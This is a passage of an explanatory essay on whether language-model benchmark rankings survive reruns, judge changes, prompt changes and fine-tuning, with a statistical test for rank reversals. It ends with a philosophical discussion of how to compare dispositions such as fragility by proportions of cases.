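With the coding description, 23% of the outcomes change, but a plain rerun (first row) changes almost as many, so the 23% can't all be attributed to the description. The 2.9% of direct reversals with the coding description is not distinguishable from the effect of rerunning. The other two changes produce two or three percentage points more reversals than a rerun does. These are reversals on single prompts, not of the overall ranking.

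Rerunning the default set-up moved the overall score by only about one point, because the changes went in both directions. Of the 105 outcomes that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. But when models have similar scores, one point can change their ranking. Three runs of the same set-up would have placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models.

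Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on three benchmarks. The share of verdicts that changed between runs ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge, the set of top-ranked models was the same in every run at every cutoff. With two Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five differed in about half of the comparisons between runs of the same judge.

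The choice of questions is a larger source of uncertainty. Ayyagari estimated how much the scores would vary with a different sample of prompts, and found that two to seven of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to distinguish from zero. This uncertainty would remain even if the judge were perfectly consistent. Ayyagari's result supports Dalerci and colleagues' advice to read a ranking as a set of broad tiers.

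Replacing the judge had more effect than rerunning it. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and the Sonnet judges ranked 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders, although some answers had been cut short, which affects these figures. Ayyagari also listed 15 results one would expect, mostly from the models' sizes, generations and public rankings. Twelve held in every run with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held with every judge.

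### A test for reversals

If two models are exactly equal and a tester compares them under two conditions, with new questions each time, chance alone decides which model comes out ahead. Apart from ties, they will swap places half the time. With the same questions in both conditions, they will swap less often, but still sometimes. We can therefore learn little about the effect of prompts from a simple count of swaps. Romanou and colleagues, for example, saw the order of six models change in 63% of cases, but they ran each test once and note that they cannot separate the effect of the prompt from that of running the model again.

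Kostić and colleagues tested each model separately with McNemar's test, which compares how many questions the model got right only before the rewording with how many it got right only afterwards. Used this way, the test can show that a model's score fell by more than chance would explain, but not that two models swapped places for reasons other than chance.

A reversal means that A is better in one condition and B is better in the other, so a test has to check both. The gap in each condition is the average, across all questions, of A's mark minus B's. Its standard error, a measure of how far the gap might be off because of the choice of questions, is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. A lead is significant at the usual 5% level if it is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. There is good evidence of a reversal if A's lead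 in one condition and B's lead in the other are both significant.

Two tests at 5% are enough here, with no stricter threshold for each. If there is no real reversal, at least one of the two leads is not real, and the test will wrongly confirm that lead no more than 5% of the time. The p-value for the reversal as a whole is simply the larger of the two. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a lead at least this large if there were no real lead.)

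For example, suppose A leads by four points in one condition and trails by four in the other, and in each condition exactly one of the models is right on 30% of the questions. With 200 questions per condition, the standard error of each lead is 3.9 points, so neither lead passes the significance test. Both would pass with about 500 questions per condition.

In Yorke's results, GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 53.5 to 49.4 when the judge gave its verdict without reasoning, which on paper puts o3-mini ahead. The 4.1-point fall is significant, but o3-mini's lead is not, because the score is only 0.6 points below 50. More than half of the prompts ended in a win or a loss, each at least 12.5 points from 50, so the standard error is at least 0.4 points and the score would have to be about 0.7 points below 50 for the lead to be significant.

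The test also assumes that the tester chose the two conditions in advance, rather than picking the two that disagreed most after seeing the results. A tester who does search for the pair can choose it using one set of questions and test it on another, or set a stricter threshold to account for the search.

### Seven reversals among six judges

Mahmood and colleagues applied this two-sided test to six models acting as judges in eight languages. The models scored the same outputs on 55 software tasks, and the researchers compared each pair of models' average scores. The strength of a reversal is the absolute value of the product of the two opposed gaps. Seven of the 15 pairs reversed significantly after a correction for multiple comparisons.

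| Pair | Languages | Strength | p-value | p-value × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 | English, Spanish | 401 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| GPT-4o, Gemini | English, Spanish | 312 | 0.002 | 0.015 |
| GPT-4o, Sonnet | Hindi, Spanish | 221 | 0.002 | 0.015 |
| GPT-4o, DeepSeek | English, Spanish | 141 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| GPT-5.4, Sonnet | Japanese, Swahili | 96 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
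| GPT-5.4, DeepSeek | Chinese, Swahili | 72 | 0.012 | 0.095 |
| Sonnet, DeepSeek | Arabic, Hindi | 38 | 0.025 | 0.197 |

A stronger reversal is not necessarily a more certain one. The reversal between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet is less than a third as strong as the one between GPT-4o and Gemini, but the evidence for it is much better. Strength depends on the product of the two gaps, so it can be large even when one gap is small. Gaps of 38 points and one point give the same strength as two gaps of about six points, though a one-point lead is far more likely to be due to chance.

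For each pair of models, Mahmood and colleagues picked the two languages with the most opposed gaps and then tested them on the same 55 tasks. Their correction accounts for the 15 pairs of models but not for this choice of languages. There were eight languages to choose from for each side of the test, so a cautious fix is to multiply every p-value by eight, as in the last column. Five of the seven reversals are still significant at the 5% level.

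This ranking orders models by the scores they gave as judges, so a high place means only that a model gave high scores. In a separate test with human preferences, Mahmood and colleagues removed each judge's language-specific interaction from its scores. The combined verdict of five judges then matched the human choice more often, rising from 68.7% to 76.6% of the time, so at least part of the interaction was error. They accept that another part could be real skill in particular languages.

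### Reversals that remain

Several results about tested models, as opposed to judges, are too large for chance to explain. When Mizrahi and colleagues changed "excludes" to "lacks" in a prompt, the two models swapped places, and their leads were more than five and thirteen standard errors, even with 100 questions. Both leads were also statistically significant in many of the reversals that Sclar and colleagues found when they changed only the layout of prompts. Chance could explain the swap between Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o on reworded theorems, because one of the two gaps was too small to rule it out.

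The reversals that have been shown to exceed chance come from studies with automatic marking, so some might shrink if a judge compared each answer with the correct one. Hua and colleagues marked answers that way, and the order of four models on GPQA Diamond still changed a good deal between templates. But they used small models from 2024 and did not test whether the changes exceeded chance. None of these studies varies the tested models' prompts, marks answers by meaning and also tests whether the leads before and after a reversal both exceed chance, so there is no reliable estimate of how often the strongest current models reverse. The evidence does support the narrower claim that changing the prompt can change which questions a model answers correctly.

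## Does the order change when each model gets the prompt that suits it best?

The comparisons so far gave every model the same prompt. A company that builds a product around one model can look for the prompt that works best with that model. Giving each model its own best prompt changes some rankings. In the most detailed study, however, it closed gaps more clearly than it reversed them, and the overall leader stayed first. Some researchers train every model on the task before testing it. Their rankings agree more from one benchmark to the next, although it is debatable whether these rankings still measure the same thing.

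### Best, average and worst

There are three simple ways to summarise a model's success rates over a condition set. The average gives every condition equal weight, the best is the highest rate under any condition, and the worst is the lowest. In the terse/detailed example, they disagree about which model is ahead:

| | Average | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Model B | 75% | 80% | 70% |
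| Leader | B | A | B |

Comparing best scores lets each model have its own prompt distribution. A reaches 90 only if all the weight is on terse prompts, and B reaches 80 only if all of it is on detailed ones, so no single weighting gives both scores. A model that leads in every condition is never behind on any of the three summaries, so if different models lead on two of the summaries, there must be a rank reversal between conditions.

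Mizrahi and colleagues recommend choosing a summary score based on how the model will be used. The best score suits a developer who will put every user's input into one fixed template. The average suits a laboratory describing a new model to people who will phrase their requests in many ways. For a product such as a chatbot with many functions, they propose multiplying the best score by one minus the gap between best and average. On this combined score, A gets 0.72 (0.90 × 0.80) and B gets 0.76 (0.80 × 0.95). B scores higher because its average is closer to its best.

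The choice of summary mattered for real models too. On LMENTRY, a set of simple language exercises, models based on LLaMA did about as well as models based on T5 when each had its best template. They trailed on average because they scored extremely poorly with many templates. On a task that asks which of two words rhymes with a third, Falcon and Vicuna shared first place with a best score of 74%, but their averages were 17% and 15%. Guessing would get about half the answers right, so with many templates these models presumably failed to reply in a form that the scoring script accepted, which lowers an average but has little effect on a best score.

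### Lucky prompts

A model's highest measured score across several prompts tends to overstate its true success rate. Suppose five prompts work equally well for a model, and each measured success rate has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the five scores will be about 1.7 points too high on average. With 200 equally good prompts and 100 questions for each, the excess could be nearly 14 points. The excess is smaller when all the prompts are tested on the same questions, because the errors then tend to go in the same direction.

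Choosing each model's best prompt on the same questions used to score it can put two models in the wrong order, especially if the search for prompts was longer for one model than for the other. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to choose the prompt on one set of questions and check it on another.

### Six models and five prompting methods

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, compared six models on seven benchmarks from HELM, a testing framework from Stanford University. They used five prompting methods:

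- HELM's usual prompt, with no worked examples and no request for reasoning.
- The same instruction in the layout of DSPy, a program for building prompts.
- The DSPy prompt with a request to reason step by step before answering.
- A reasoning prompt with up to three worked examples, which the software picks by trying random combinations.
- A reasoning prompt for which the software searches over both the examples and the wording of the instruction.

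The last two methods produce a separate prompt for each model and benchmark. The software chose these prompts using questions that were not in the final test.

When each model used its best method of the five, scores rose by about six points on average, and the order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The table shows three of the changes, with 95% intervals. Each of these benchmarks had 1,000 questions.

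| Benchmark | Model | HELM's prompt | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.0% ± 2.3 | 84.2% ± 2.3 |
| | GPT-4o | 81.1% ± 2.4 | 90.7% ± 1.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | o3 Mini | 77.1% ± 3.1 | 78.4% ± 3.1 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% ± 2.7 | 80.6% ± 2.4 |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | o3 Mini | 34.0% ± 2.9 | 34.7% ± 3.0 |
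| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.0% ± 2.5 | 35.3% ± 3.0 |

GSM8K has the clearest reversal of the three. If we treat the scores as independent, Gemini's lead with HELM's prompt is 1.7 standard errors and GPT-4o's later lead is 4.3. A significant reversal requires each lead to be more than 1.645 standard errors, and Gemini's is only just above that. It would probably not be significant after correcting for the many pairs of models and benchmarks in the study. GPT-4o also led with all four of the other methods. Changing to DSPy's layout, without asking for reasoning, was enough to put GPT-4o ahead by 84.6% to 77.3%.

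On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini's lead is 0.4 standard errors and Claude's is 1.1. The two models were nearly tied both before and after the swap, which chance could easily explain.

On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini leads Claude by 13 points with HELM's prompt, or more than six standard errors. When each model gets its best prompt, Claude leads by 0.6 points, which is only 0.3 standard errors and so a tie. o3 Mini is still ahead on the other two summaries. Its average over the five methods is 34.1% to Claude's 29.1%, and its worst score is 33.4% to Claude's 20.6%. A user who can choose the prompt therefore has little reason to prefer either model on this test, but o3 Mini is the better choice for a user who can't.

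Most of Claude's gain seems to come from the request to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ran without its reasoning mode, scored about 21% with the two prompts that did not ask for reasoning and 34% to 35% with the three that did. o3 Mini reasons before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask it to, and its score hardly changed between methods. Aali and colleagues tested the effect of the reasoning step directly on GPT-4o by adding or removing it while keeping the instructions and examples the same. GPT-4o averaged 19.9% without the step and 26.8% with it. HELM gave every model the same prompt, but under that prompt some models answered without reasoning while o3 Mini reasoned anyway.

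Qwen3 4B, a much smaller model, caught up with Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU-Pro in a similar way. It was almost 20 points behind with HELM's prompt, but when each model got its best prompt, it was 0.1 points ahead, which is another tie.

o3 Mini stayed first overall across the seven benchmarks. Its average place worsened from 1.29 to 1.57, while Claude's improved from 2.43 to 2.29. The gap between their average scores fell from about six points to about three.

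Luck may have raised the scores a little, because the researchers chose among the five methods using the final test scores. They also ran each prompt search only once, and the intervals do not include how much the results might vary between searches. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and asking a model to reason should make less difference to newer models that reason by default.

A similar experiment changed the order much more. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) used software to improve the prompt separately for each of five unnamed models from 2024, then compared each new ranking with the one from the default prompts. When the software rewrote only the instructions, Kendall's tau averaged 0.23 over eight datasets, meaning roughly 38% of model pairs changed places. When it also chose worked examples, tau averaged 0.36 over three datasets. On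 GSM8K, an open model with 8 billion parameters moved into first place.

Some of these changes were probably swaps between nearly equal scores. On OpenbookQA, the models already did very well and gained little from new prompts, yet tau was −0.11. Scores also barely moved on a task where models sort requests to a digital assistant, but tau there was 0.95. Sadjoli and colleagues did not repeat the optimisation, so it is unclear how many swaps would happen again.

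### One model's best prompt against its rivals' worst

An unfair choice of prompts can change a ranking far more. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) measured how large this effect can get for embedding models. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers instead of writing a reply. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, which is useful for searching and sorting documents. Many of these models also take a short instruction describing the task.

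The researchers tested six embedding models on 11 tasks with about 40 instructions per task. They then recomputed the overall ranking, giving one model its best instructions and varying those of its rivals. When the rivals had their worst instructions, any of the six could come first, including bge-small, which was last with the default instructions. When the rivals kept their defaults, the changes were smaller, though bge-large still rose from fifth to third.

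The first result is easy to overinterpret. In the terse/detailed example, A's best score of 90 beats B's worst of 70, and B's best of 80 beats A's worst of 50, so either model can come first. On a single task, this is possible unless one model's worst score is at least as high as the other's best, which is a much stronger condition than leading under every prompt. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen present the result as an upper bound because it requires one party to choose the instructions for every model.

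The comparison with default instructions is more realistic. MTEB, the benchmark used in the study, lets developers supply the instructions for their own models, and most of the models had published scores above the median score the researchers found. A developer can cause this unintentionally by publishing the instruction that worked best during development. The study covers only small models, with at most 0.6 billion parameters, and its results may not carry over to language models that write replies.

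### Training every model before the test

A model may also do well on a test because its training included many similar questions. A good prompt can partly make up for a lack of such training. Another approach is to fine-tune the models, which means giving each one the same further training on examples of the task.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 models before and after fine-tuning them all on the same data. Before fine-tuning, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computing power. After fine-tuning, the old and new models did not differ significantly. Models' ranks on GSM8K changed by 7.7 places on average, and one model's rank changed by 21.

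They also linked the newer models' advantage to the format of the questions. On ARC and HellaSwag, testers often show only the question and compare the probabilities the model assigns to each full answer. Newer models had no significant lead in this format. When the researchers listed the answers with letters and asked for a letter, newer models did much better than older ones on the same questions. Fine-tuning every model on other multiple-choice questions removed that lead. So at least some of the differences that appear when the format changes come from unequal practice with the format.

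Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the method, which they call train-before-test, on a larger scale in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters separately for each of 24 benchmarks. Fine-tuning raised the average tau between rankings from different benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, a weaker kind of practice, raised the average only to 0.61.

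This is agreement between benchmarks, such as one mathematics test and another, and not between different prompts for the same test. It also depends heavily on differences in size:

| Models compared | Average tau, tested as they are | Average tau, trained first |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 6 to 7 billion parameters | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.43 |

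Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a tau of 0.28 means that two benchmarks still put about 36% of model pairs in opposite orders. The figure for all 61 models is high in large part because large models beat very small ones on almost everything. After training, a single factor accounts for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and this factor rises with the computing power used to build the model. This is much less helpful for choosing between two models of similar size.

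Fine-tuning also needs suitable training data, which many benchmarks lack, and the choice of data can change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one model on four different sets of 1,000 mathematics examples, and its scores on the same test differed by more than 16 points. A tester who trains models first therefore has to choose a training set as well as a prompt.

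Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and needs only one example with a known answer. The model first practises on that example until it has learned what form an answer should take. It then answers each test question 32 times and is rewarded for answers that match the most common one, so this step doesn't use the test's correct answers. With this method, the correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, rose from 0.58 to 0.91.

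Wang and Heckel also compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions of it that other teams had trained to reason better. Those versions' published scores were 27 points higher on average, but the gap almost disappeared once all the models had the same practice. The published scores came from several papers, so differences in testing methods may explain part of the original gap. One version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept its lead.

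### Is it still the same property?

Unlike a new prompt, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. A high score after fine-tuning might mean that the model could already do the task and only needed to learn the format, or that the training taught it something new.

The reinforcement-learning results favour the first explanation, at least for some tasks. On a benchmark of hospital cases, the method raised MedGemma-3-4B's score from 69.4% to 86%. Training on one labelled case and the model's own majority answers is unlikely to have taught it much medicine. The MMLU results also favour this explanation, because the training questions were largely about reading comprehension, while MMLU tests general knowledge.

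The second explanation is harder to rule out when the training is extensive. For GSM8K, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 600,000 mathematics examples, enough to teach problem-solving methods as well as the format. *No Second Run* (2026) separates learning ability from the starting score, and reports that a model with a lower score can overtake one that started higher after enough fine-tuning. It estimates what a model can already do from its highest score over several test set-ups, much like a best-prompt score. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) also distinguishes what a model knows from what it can learn to do.

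Zhang and colleagues call what they measure "potential" and say that measuring it should complement ordinary testing. That seems right, since the two methods can produce different rankings of the same models that are both correct. A hospital that plans to fine-tune an open model on its own records should look at scores after fine-tuning. The help desk from the terse/detailed example uses its model as sold, so it should look at scores on terse prompts, even if another model would do better with a longer prompt or after fine-tuning.

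## What does "more fragile than" mean if dispositions are a matter of proportion?

The help desk and the hospital each have a use in mind, and that use determines which scores matter. People also call one glass more fragile than another without a use in mind, and philosophers have tried to say what makes such a comparison true. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, propose in effect that the more fragile glass is the one that would break in a larger proportion of cases. This gives sensible answers for most pairs of objects, but no clear answer when two objects break under different kinds of stress, because the result then depends on how much each kind counts.

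### Would it break if dropped?

Fragility is a disposition, a property that concerns what a thing would do in certain circumstances, so a glass can be fragile for years without breaking. Philosophers usually describe a disposition by its stimulus condition, which triggers it, and its manifestation, which is what then happens. In the standard example for fragility, the stimulus condition is being dropped and the manifestation is breaking.

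The simple conditional analysis turns this description into a definition. Write C for the stimulus condition and M for the manifestation:

An object is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if C were the case.

On this analysis, a glass is fragile when it would break if dropped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006, revised 2018) lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among the analysis's supporters. The standard theory of "would" statements explains them through possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "The glass would break if dropped" is true if the glass breaks in all the worlds where someone drops it and everything else is as close as possible to how it actually is.

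The analysis has well-known counterexamples. A fink changes the disposition at the moment of the test. For example, a device might make a dead electrical wire live whenever a conductor touches it. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, so the analysis wrongly counts it as live. A mask blocks the disposition's effect without removing the disposition. A glass wrapped in thick packing material wouldn't break if dropped, but it is still fragile.

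### One weak spot and one safe fall

A natural way to try to save the analysis is to make the stimulus condition more specific, but Manley and Wasserman argue that this strategy fails too. "Fragile" might mean "would break if dropped on Earth from one metre, through ordinary air, onto a surface of a certain hardness". The packing material would then no longer be a problem, because a padded fall doesn't meet that condition. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, sets out their reasons for rejecting the strategy.

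They imagine a sturdy concrete block with one weak spot. It withstands almost any blow, but a fall onto one particular corner, at exactly the right angle and force, sets off a chain reaction that breaks it. If the specific definition happens to describe that fall, the block counts as fragile, which it plainly isn't.

Conversely, a crystal glass might break in every kind of fall except the one the definition describes, and it would then wrongly count as not fragile. So a thing can be fragile without breaking in every kind of fall, and breaking in one specific kind isn't enough to make it fragile.

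Comparisons raise a more general difficulty. A champagne glass is more fragile than a tumbler, and a tumbler is more fragile than a brick, but a conditional is either true or false. If the champagne glass and the tumbler would both break when dropped, the conditional "if dropped, it would break" is true of both and gives no reason to rank one above the other. Adding detail doesn't help, because a detailed conditional is also either true or false.

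The standard for calling something fragile also varies with context. Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, notes that what counts as fragile in aeronautics may not count as fragile in ordinary life. This would be easy to explain if fragility came in degrees and each context set its own minimum, but a single conditional provides no degrees.

### Counting the ways to fall

Manley and Wasserman therefore replace the single conditional with a large number of them. Their principle, PROP, is:

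A thing has the disposition to M when C if and only if, in a suitable proportion of C-cases, it would M.

A C-case is one specific way the stimulus condition C can come about, much as a prompt is one specific way of setting a task. If C is being dropped, one C-case might be a fall from 80 centimetres onto an oak floor, rim first. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, explains that the laws of nature and the object's intrinsic properties, such as its molecular structure, stay the same in every C-case, while the surroundings can vary.

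Suppose there are 1,000 ways to fall. The concrete block breaks in one of them, a tumbler in 600 and the crystal glass in 999. If a thing must break in at least half the cases to count as fragile in an ordinary context, the glass and the tumbler are fragile and the block is not. An engineer who worries about aircraft parts might set the minimum at 5%. A glass wrapped in packing material still counts as fragile, since few of the 1,000 falls involve packing and the glass would break in the rest.

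According to the comparative principle, MORE, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, x is more disposed to break when dropped than y if x would break in a greater proportion of the C-cases. The crystal glass is more fragile than the tumbler because it would break in 999 of the cases and the tumbler in 600. The comparison doesn't require a minimum proportion, so the cook and the engineer can agree on it even if they disagree about which things to call fragile.

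### Measuring infinitely many cases

Real falls can start from any height and land at any angle, so there are infinitely many C-cases. Counting doesn't help us compare infinite sets of this kind. Manley and Wasserman give the example of a line that runs from 1 to 100 metres. The stretch from 1 to 2 has as many points as the stretch from 2 to 100, in the sense of "as many" that mathematicians use for infinite sets, although it seems obvious that it has fewer. We can pair every point in the short stretch with exactly one in the long stretch by multiplying its position by 98 and subtracting 96. This pairs 1 with 2, 1.5 with 51, and 2 with 100, and leaves no point unpaired.

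Length gives the answer we wanted, since the second stretch is 98 times as long. To speak of a proportion of C-cases, we need a measure, which is a way to compare the sizes of sets of falls as length compares the sizes of sets of points on a line. Vetter reports in *Dispositions without Conditionals* that Manley and Wasserman suggest two candidates and are doubtful about both. One is the Liouville measure, which physicists use to assign volumes to sets of possible physical states. The other is objective probability. Manley and Wasserman add that some vagueness in talk about dispositions is acceptable, so there need not be a single correct measure.

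How we measure falls can change the proportions a lot. Suppose that falls range from 0 to 10 metres and that a cup survives every fall of less than one metre and breaks in all the others. If we measure falls by height, the cup breaks in 90% of them. A cup's landing speed rises with the square root of the height, so a one-metre fall ends at 32% of the speed of a ten-metre fall. If we measure falls by landing speed, the cup breaks in 68% of them. A sturdier cup that survives falls of up to two metres breaks in 80% by height and 55% by speed. The order of the two cups is the same on both measures.

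The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more pessimistic. It notes that various factors are supposed to affect how much each case counts, including how similar the case is to the actual world. It doubts that ordinary speakers, who use "fragile" without difficulty, could have access to such a complicated standard.

Vetter avoids infinite sets by choosing a finite sample of cases in which the external circumstances vary as much as possible. In her example of irascibility, Ann gets angry whenever someone shouts at her, however slightly, and never otherwise. Betty sometimes gets angry when people shout at her, stare at her, or politely ask her to wait, or when she doesn't get the dessert she wanted. Vetter argues that Betty is more irascible even if the two get angry in about the same proportion of cases.

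To see how her method produces this result, suppose that half of all cases involve shouting, that Ann gets angry in those cases and no others, and that Betty gets angry half the time in every kind of case. Both then get angry in 50% of cases. A varied sample might instead contain equal numbers of shouting, staring, waiting and dessert cases. Ann gets angry in 25% of that sample and Betty still in 50%. Betty now ranks higher because shouting makes up a quarter of the cases instead of half, so choosing a varied sample means choosing how much weight each kind of case gets.

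### A vase that might survive any fall

Even with a satisfactory measure, PROP has trouble with chance. Vetter imagines an object with a 99% chance of breaking in each possible fall. It is surely fragile. But PROP counts a C-case only if the object *would* break in it, which means that it breaks in all the closest worlds where that fall happens. In every C-case, the object survives in some of those worlds, so no C-case counts and the proportion is zero.

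The crystal glass doesn't have this problem because it survives in only one kind of fall, so PROP loses only one case, whereas the 99% object sometimes survives in every kind. Objects like the 99% object may be common. Vetter cites John Hawthorne's point that, on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, any dropped plate has a tiny chance of flying off sideways.

The difficulty arises because C-cases are types of event, and one type can turn out in more than one way. Vetter proposes to make each C-case a centred world, which is a complete possible history together with a particular object and time in it. In a complete history, an object either breaks or doesn't, so the 99% object breaks in about 99% of C-cases. In a 2007 paper, Manley and Wasserman had described C-cases as roughly centred worlds, but they allowed a C-case to leave out facts that make no causal difference to the outcome,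 which Vetter considers a mistake.

Manley and Wasserman suggest dealing with chance by replacing "would break" with "would probably break". They recognise that this isn't enough for comparisons, because a case where a thing is almost certain to break should count for more than one where it is only fairly likely to. Vetter objects that the suggestion requires two cut-offs, one for how probable breaking must be in each case and one for how many cases are needed.

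Two invented vases show why the extra cut-off matters. Vase X has a 60% chance of breaking in every fall. Vase Y is certain to break in 60% of falls and certain to survive the rest.

| What we count | Vase X | Vase Y |
|---|---|---|
| Complete histories in which the vase breaks | 60% | 60% |
| Falls with more than a 50% chance of breaking | 100% | 60% |
| Falls with more than a 90% chance of breaking | 0% | 60% |

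X is more fragile if "probably" means "with a chance of more than 50%", but Y is more fragile if it means "more than 90%". Counting complete histories makes X and Y equally fragile and avoids the second cut-off.

A possible drawback of Vetter's proposal is that nobody can think through complete histories of the world when deciding how to carry a vase. Manley and Wasserman wanted their theory to explain why we treat fragile things with care, and their explanation is that we know many kinds of rough handling would break them. Vetter replies that it is still reasonable to rely on this knowledge. As long as objects like the 99% one are rare, a thing that breaks in many complete histories would usually also break in many ordinary kinds of fall.

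### What proportion is suitable?

The word "suitable" in PROP causes a different problem. An early version had "most" instead, but Manley and Wasserman wanted to allow for people like Fred, who is disposed to become violent in the evening even though he would do so on only about a third of evenings. They also wanted to cover dispositions with no particular stimulus. A talkative person talks when happy or sad, alone or in company, so the C-cases for talkativeness are situations of any kind. Fragility might be like this too, since a thing that broke for no reason would also be showing its fragility.

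Vetter compares the proportions that these examples require:

| Disposition | Cases that count | Proportion needed |
|---|---|---|
| To break when dropped | falls | perhaps 70% |
| To become violent in the evening (Fred) | evenings | a third or less |
| To break | all situations | perhaps below 1% |

The last figure is low because in most possible situations a glass is standing safely in a cupboard. Vetter asks what a "suitable" proportion is supposed to be suitable *for*. "Probably" always indicates a high proportion, but a suitable proportion can be almost anywhere between none and all, so calling a proportion "suitable" explains very little about what dispositions have in common.

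Her preferred solution is to count all situations for every disposition and require only a small proportion. A fragile thing is then one that can easily break. In *Dispositions without Conditionals*, she contrasts "fragile" with "breakable", which requires only one possible case of breaking. The concrete block and steel bridges are breakable but not fragile.

Manley and Wasserman replied in 2011 that this proposal is appealingly simple but not flexible enough. They argue that a small proportion of situations is not always sufficient for having a disposition. Vetter quotes their example of an atom that would remain stable in far more than a negligible proportion of situations but still doesn't count as disposed to remain stable. They also object that some dispositions have an explicit stimulus, such as the disposition to sneeze when near flowers.

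Vetter answers that stability is the absence of a disposition to change. A robust object must stay whole in most situations because a fragile one needs to break in only a few. She handles sneezing by building the cause into the manifestation, so that the disposition is to be caused by flowers to sneeze. She also questions how far arguments can rely on the phrase "disposed to". In a collection of 425 million words of American English, she found 226 relevant uses. Only six involved "if" or "when", and none described a lasting property of a lifeless physical object. This is good evidence that philosophers use the phrase in a technical sense. Her answer about the atom is less secure, because it depends on deciding which member of a pair such as "fragile" and "robust" is the real disposition.

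This disagreement matters less for comparisons, which need no minimum proportion. If two glasses break only in falls, one in 70% of them and the other in 50%, and falls make up 1% of all situations, then the glasses break in 0.7% and 0.5% of all situations. The order stays the same, but it can change if one of the glasses also breaks in other situations.

### More cases or less force?

A simpler way to compare fragile things is to ask how hard we have to hit them to break them. Vetter describes three vases. Meissen breaks under any blow of at least 1 newton (roughly the weight of a small apple), Ming breaks under any blow of at least 5 newtons, and Amphora is slightly sturdier than Ming. She observes that more fragile things generally take less force to break.

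She argues that no single conditional about force can define what the three vases share. "It would break under any blow of at least 5 newtons" is true of Ming but false of Amphora. Meissen would surely show its fragility by breaking under a blow of 2 newtons, but this definition covers only blows of 5 newtons or more. Lowering the minimum to 1 newton makes the conditional false of Ming. Raising it to 10 newtons makes it true of all three, but then a vase that breaks under a blow of 8 newtons doesn't count as showing its fragility.

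Ranking the vases by the force needed to break them works better, and here it gives the same order as proportion. If Amphora needs 7 newtons and all blows between 0 and 10 newtons count equally, Meissen breaks in 90% of cases, Ming in 50% and Amphora in 30%. Every blow that breaks Ming also breaks Meissen, so no other weighting of the blows could make Ming more fragile than Meissen.

The two methods disagree about a variant of the concrete block. Suppose its weak corner breaks under a blow of half a newton at exactly the right angle, and the block survives every other blow. Judged by the least force that can break it, the block is the most fragile of the four objects, since Meissen needs twice as much. Judged by proportion, it is the least fragile, which is clearly the better answer. We could instead average the breaking force over all the spots and angles, but we would still have to decide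 how much each one counts, as we do with proportions.

For a similar reason, Vetter rejects another alternative to proportion, the view philosophers sometimes hold that one thing could happen more easily than another if it happens in a world closer to some ideal, such as a perfectly normal course of events. Landing on the weak corner can be just as normal as landing on any other. The block would then break in a very normal world, and might count as more fragile than a champagne glass that breaks in many slightly less normal ones. Vetter concludes that a single way of breaking isn't enough to make a thing fragile, however close to the ideal it is.

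### The cup and the plate

Force also fails as a standard when the stresses differ in kind. A glass can break when it falls or when a soprano sings to it, and Vetter mentions that a fragile old wooden chair may split when someone moves it somewhere warmer or colder. A cup might often break in short falls but always survive boiling water, while a plate survives the falls but often cracks in the water.

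| | Short falls | Boiling water |
|---|---|---|
| Cup breaks in | 80% | 0% |
| Plate breaks in | 0% | 40% |

Suppose these are the only cases that count, and let f be the share of them that are falls. The cup breaks in 80f per cent of all cases and the plate in 40(1 − f) per cent, so the cup is more fragile when f is more than one third.

| Share of falls | Cup breaks in | Plate breaks in | More fragile |
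|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 36% | plate |
| one third | 26.7% | 26.7% | equal |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | cup |

MORE requires us to compare proportions but doesn't specify f. The cup is definitely more disposed to break when dropped, and the plate is definitely more disposed to break in boiling water. We could limit "fragile" to falls and blows, which would make the cup more fragile. But this narrower meaning excludes the wooden chair, and it doesn't help anyone who wants to know which object is more liable to break in general.

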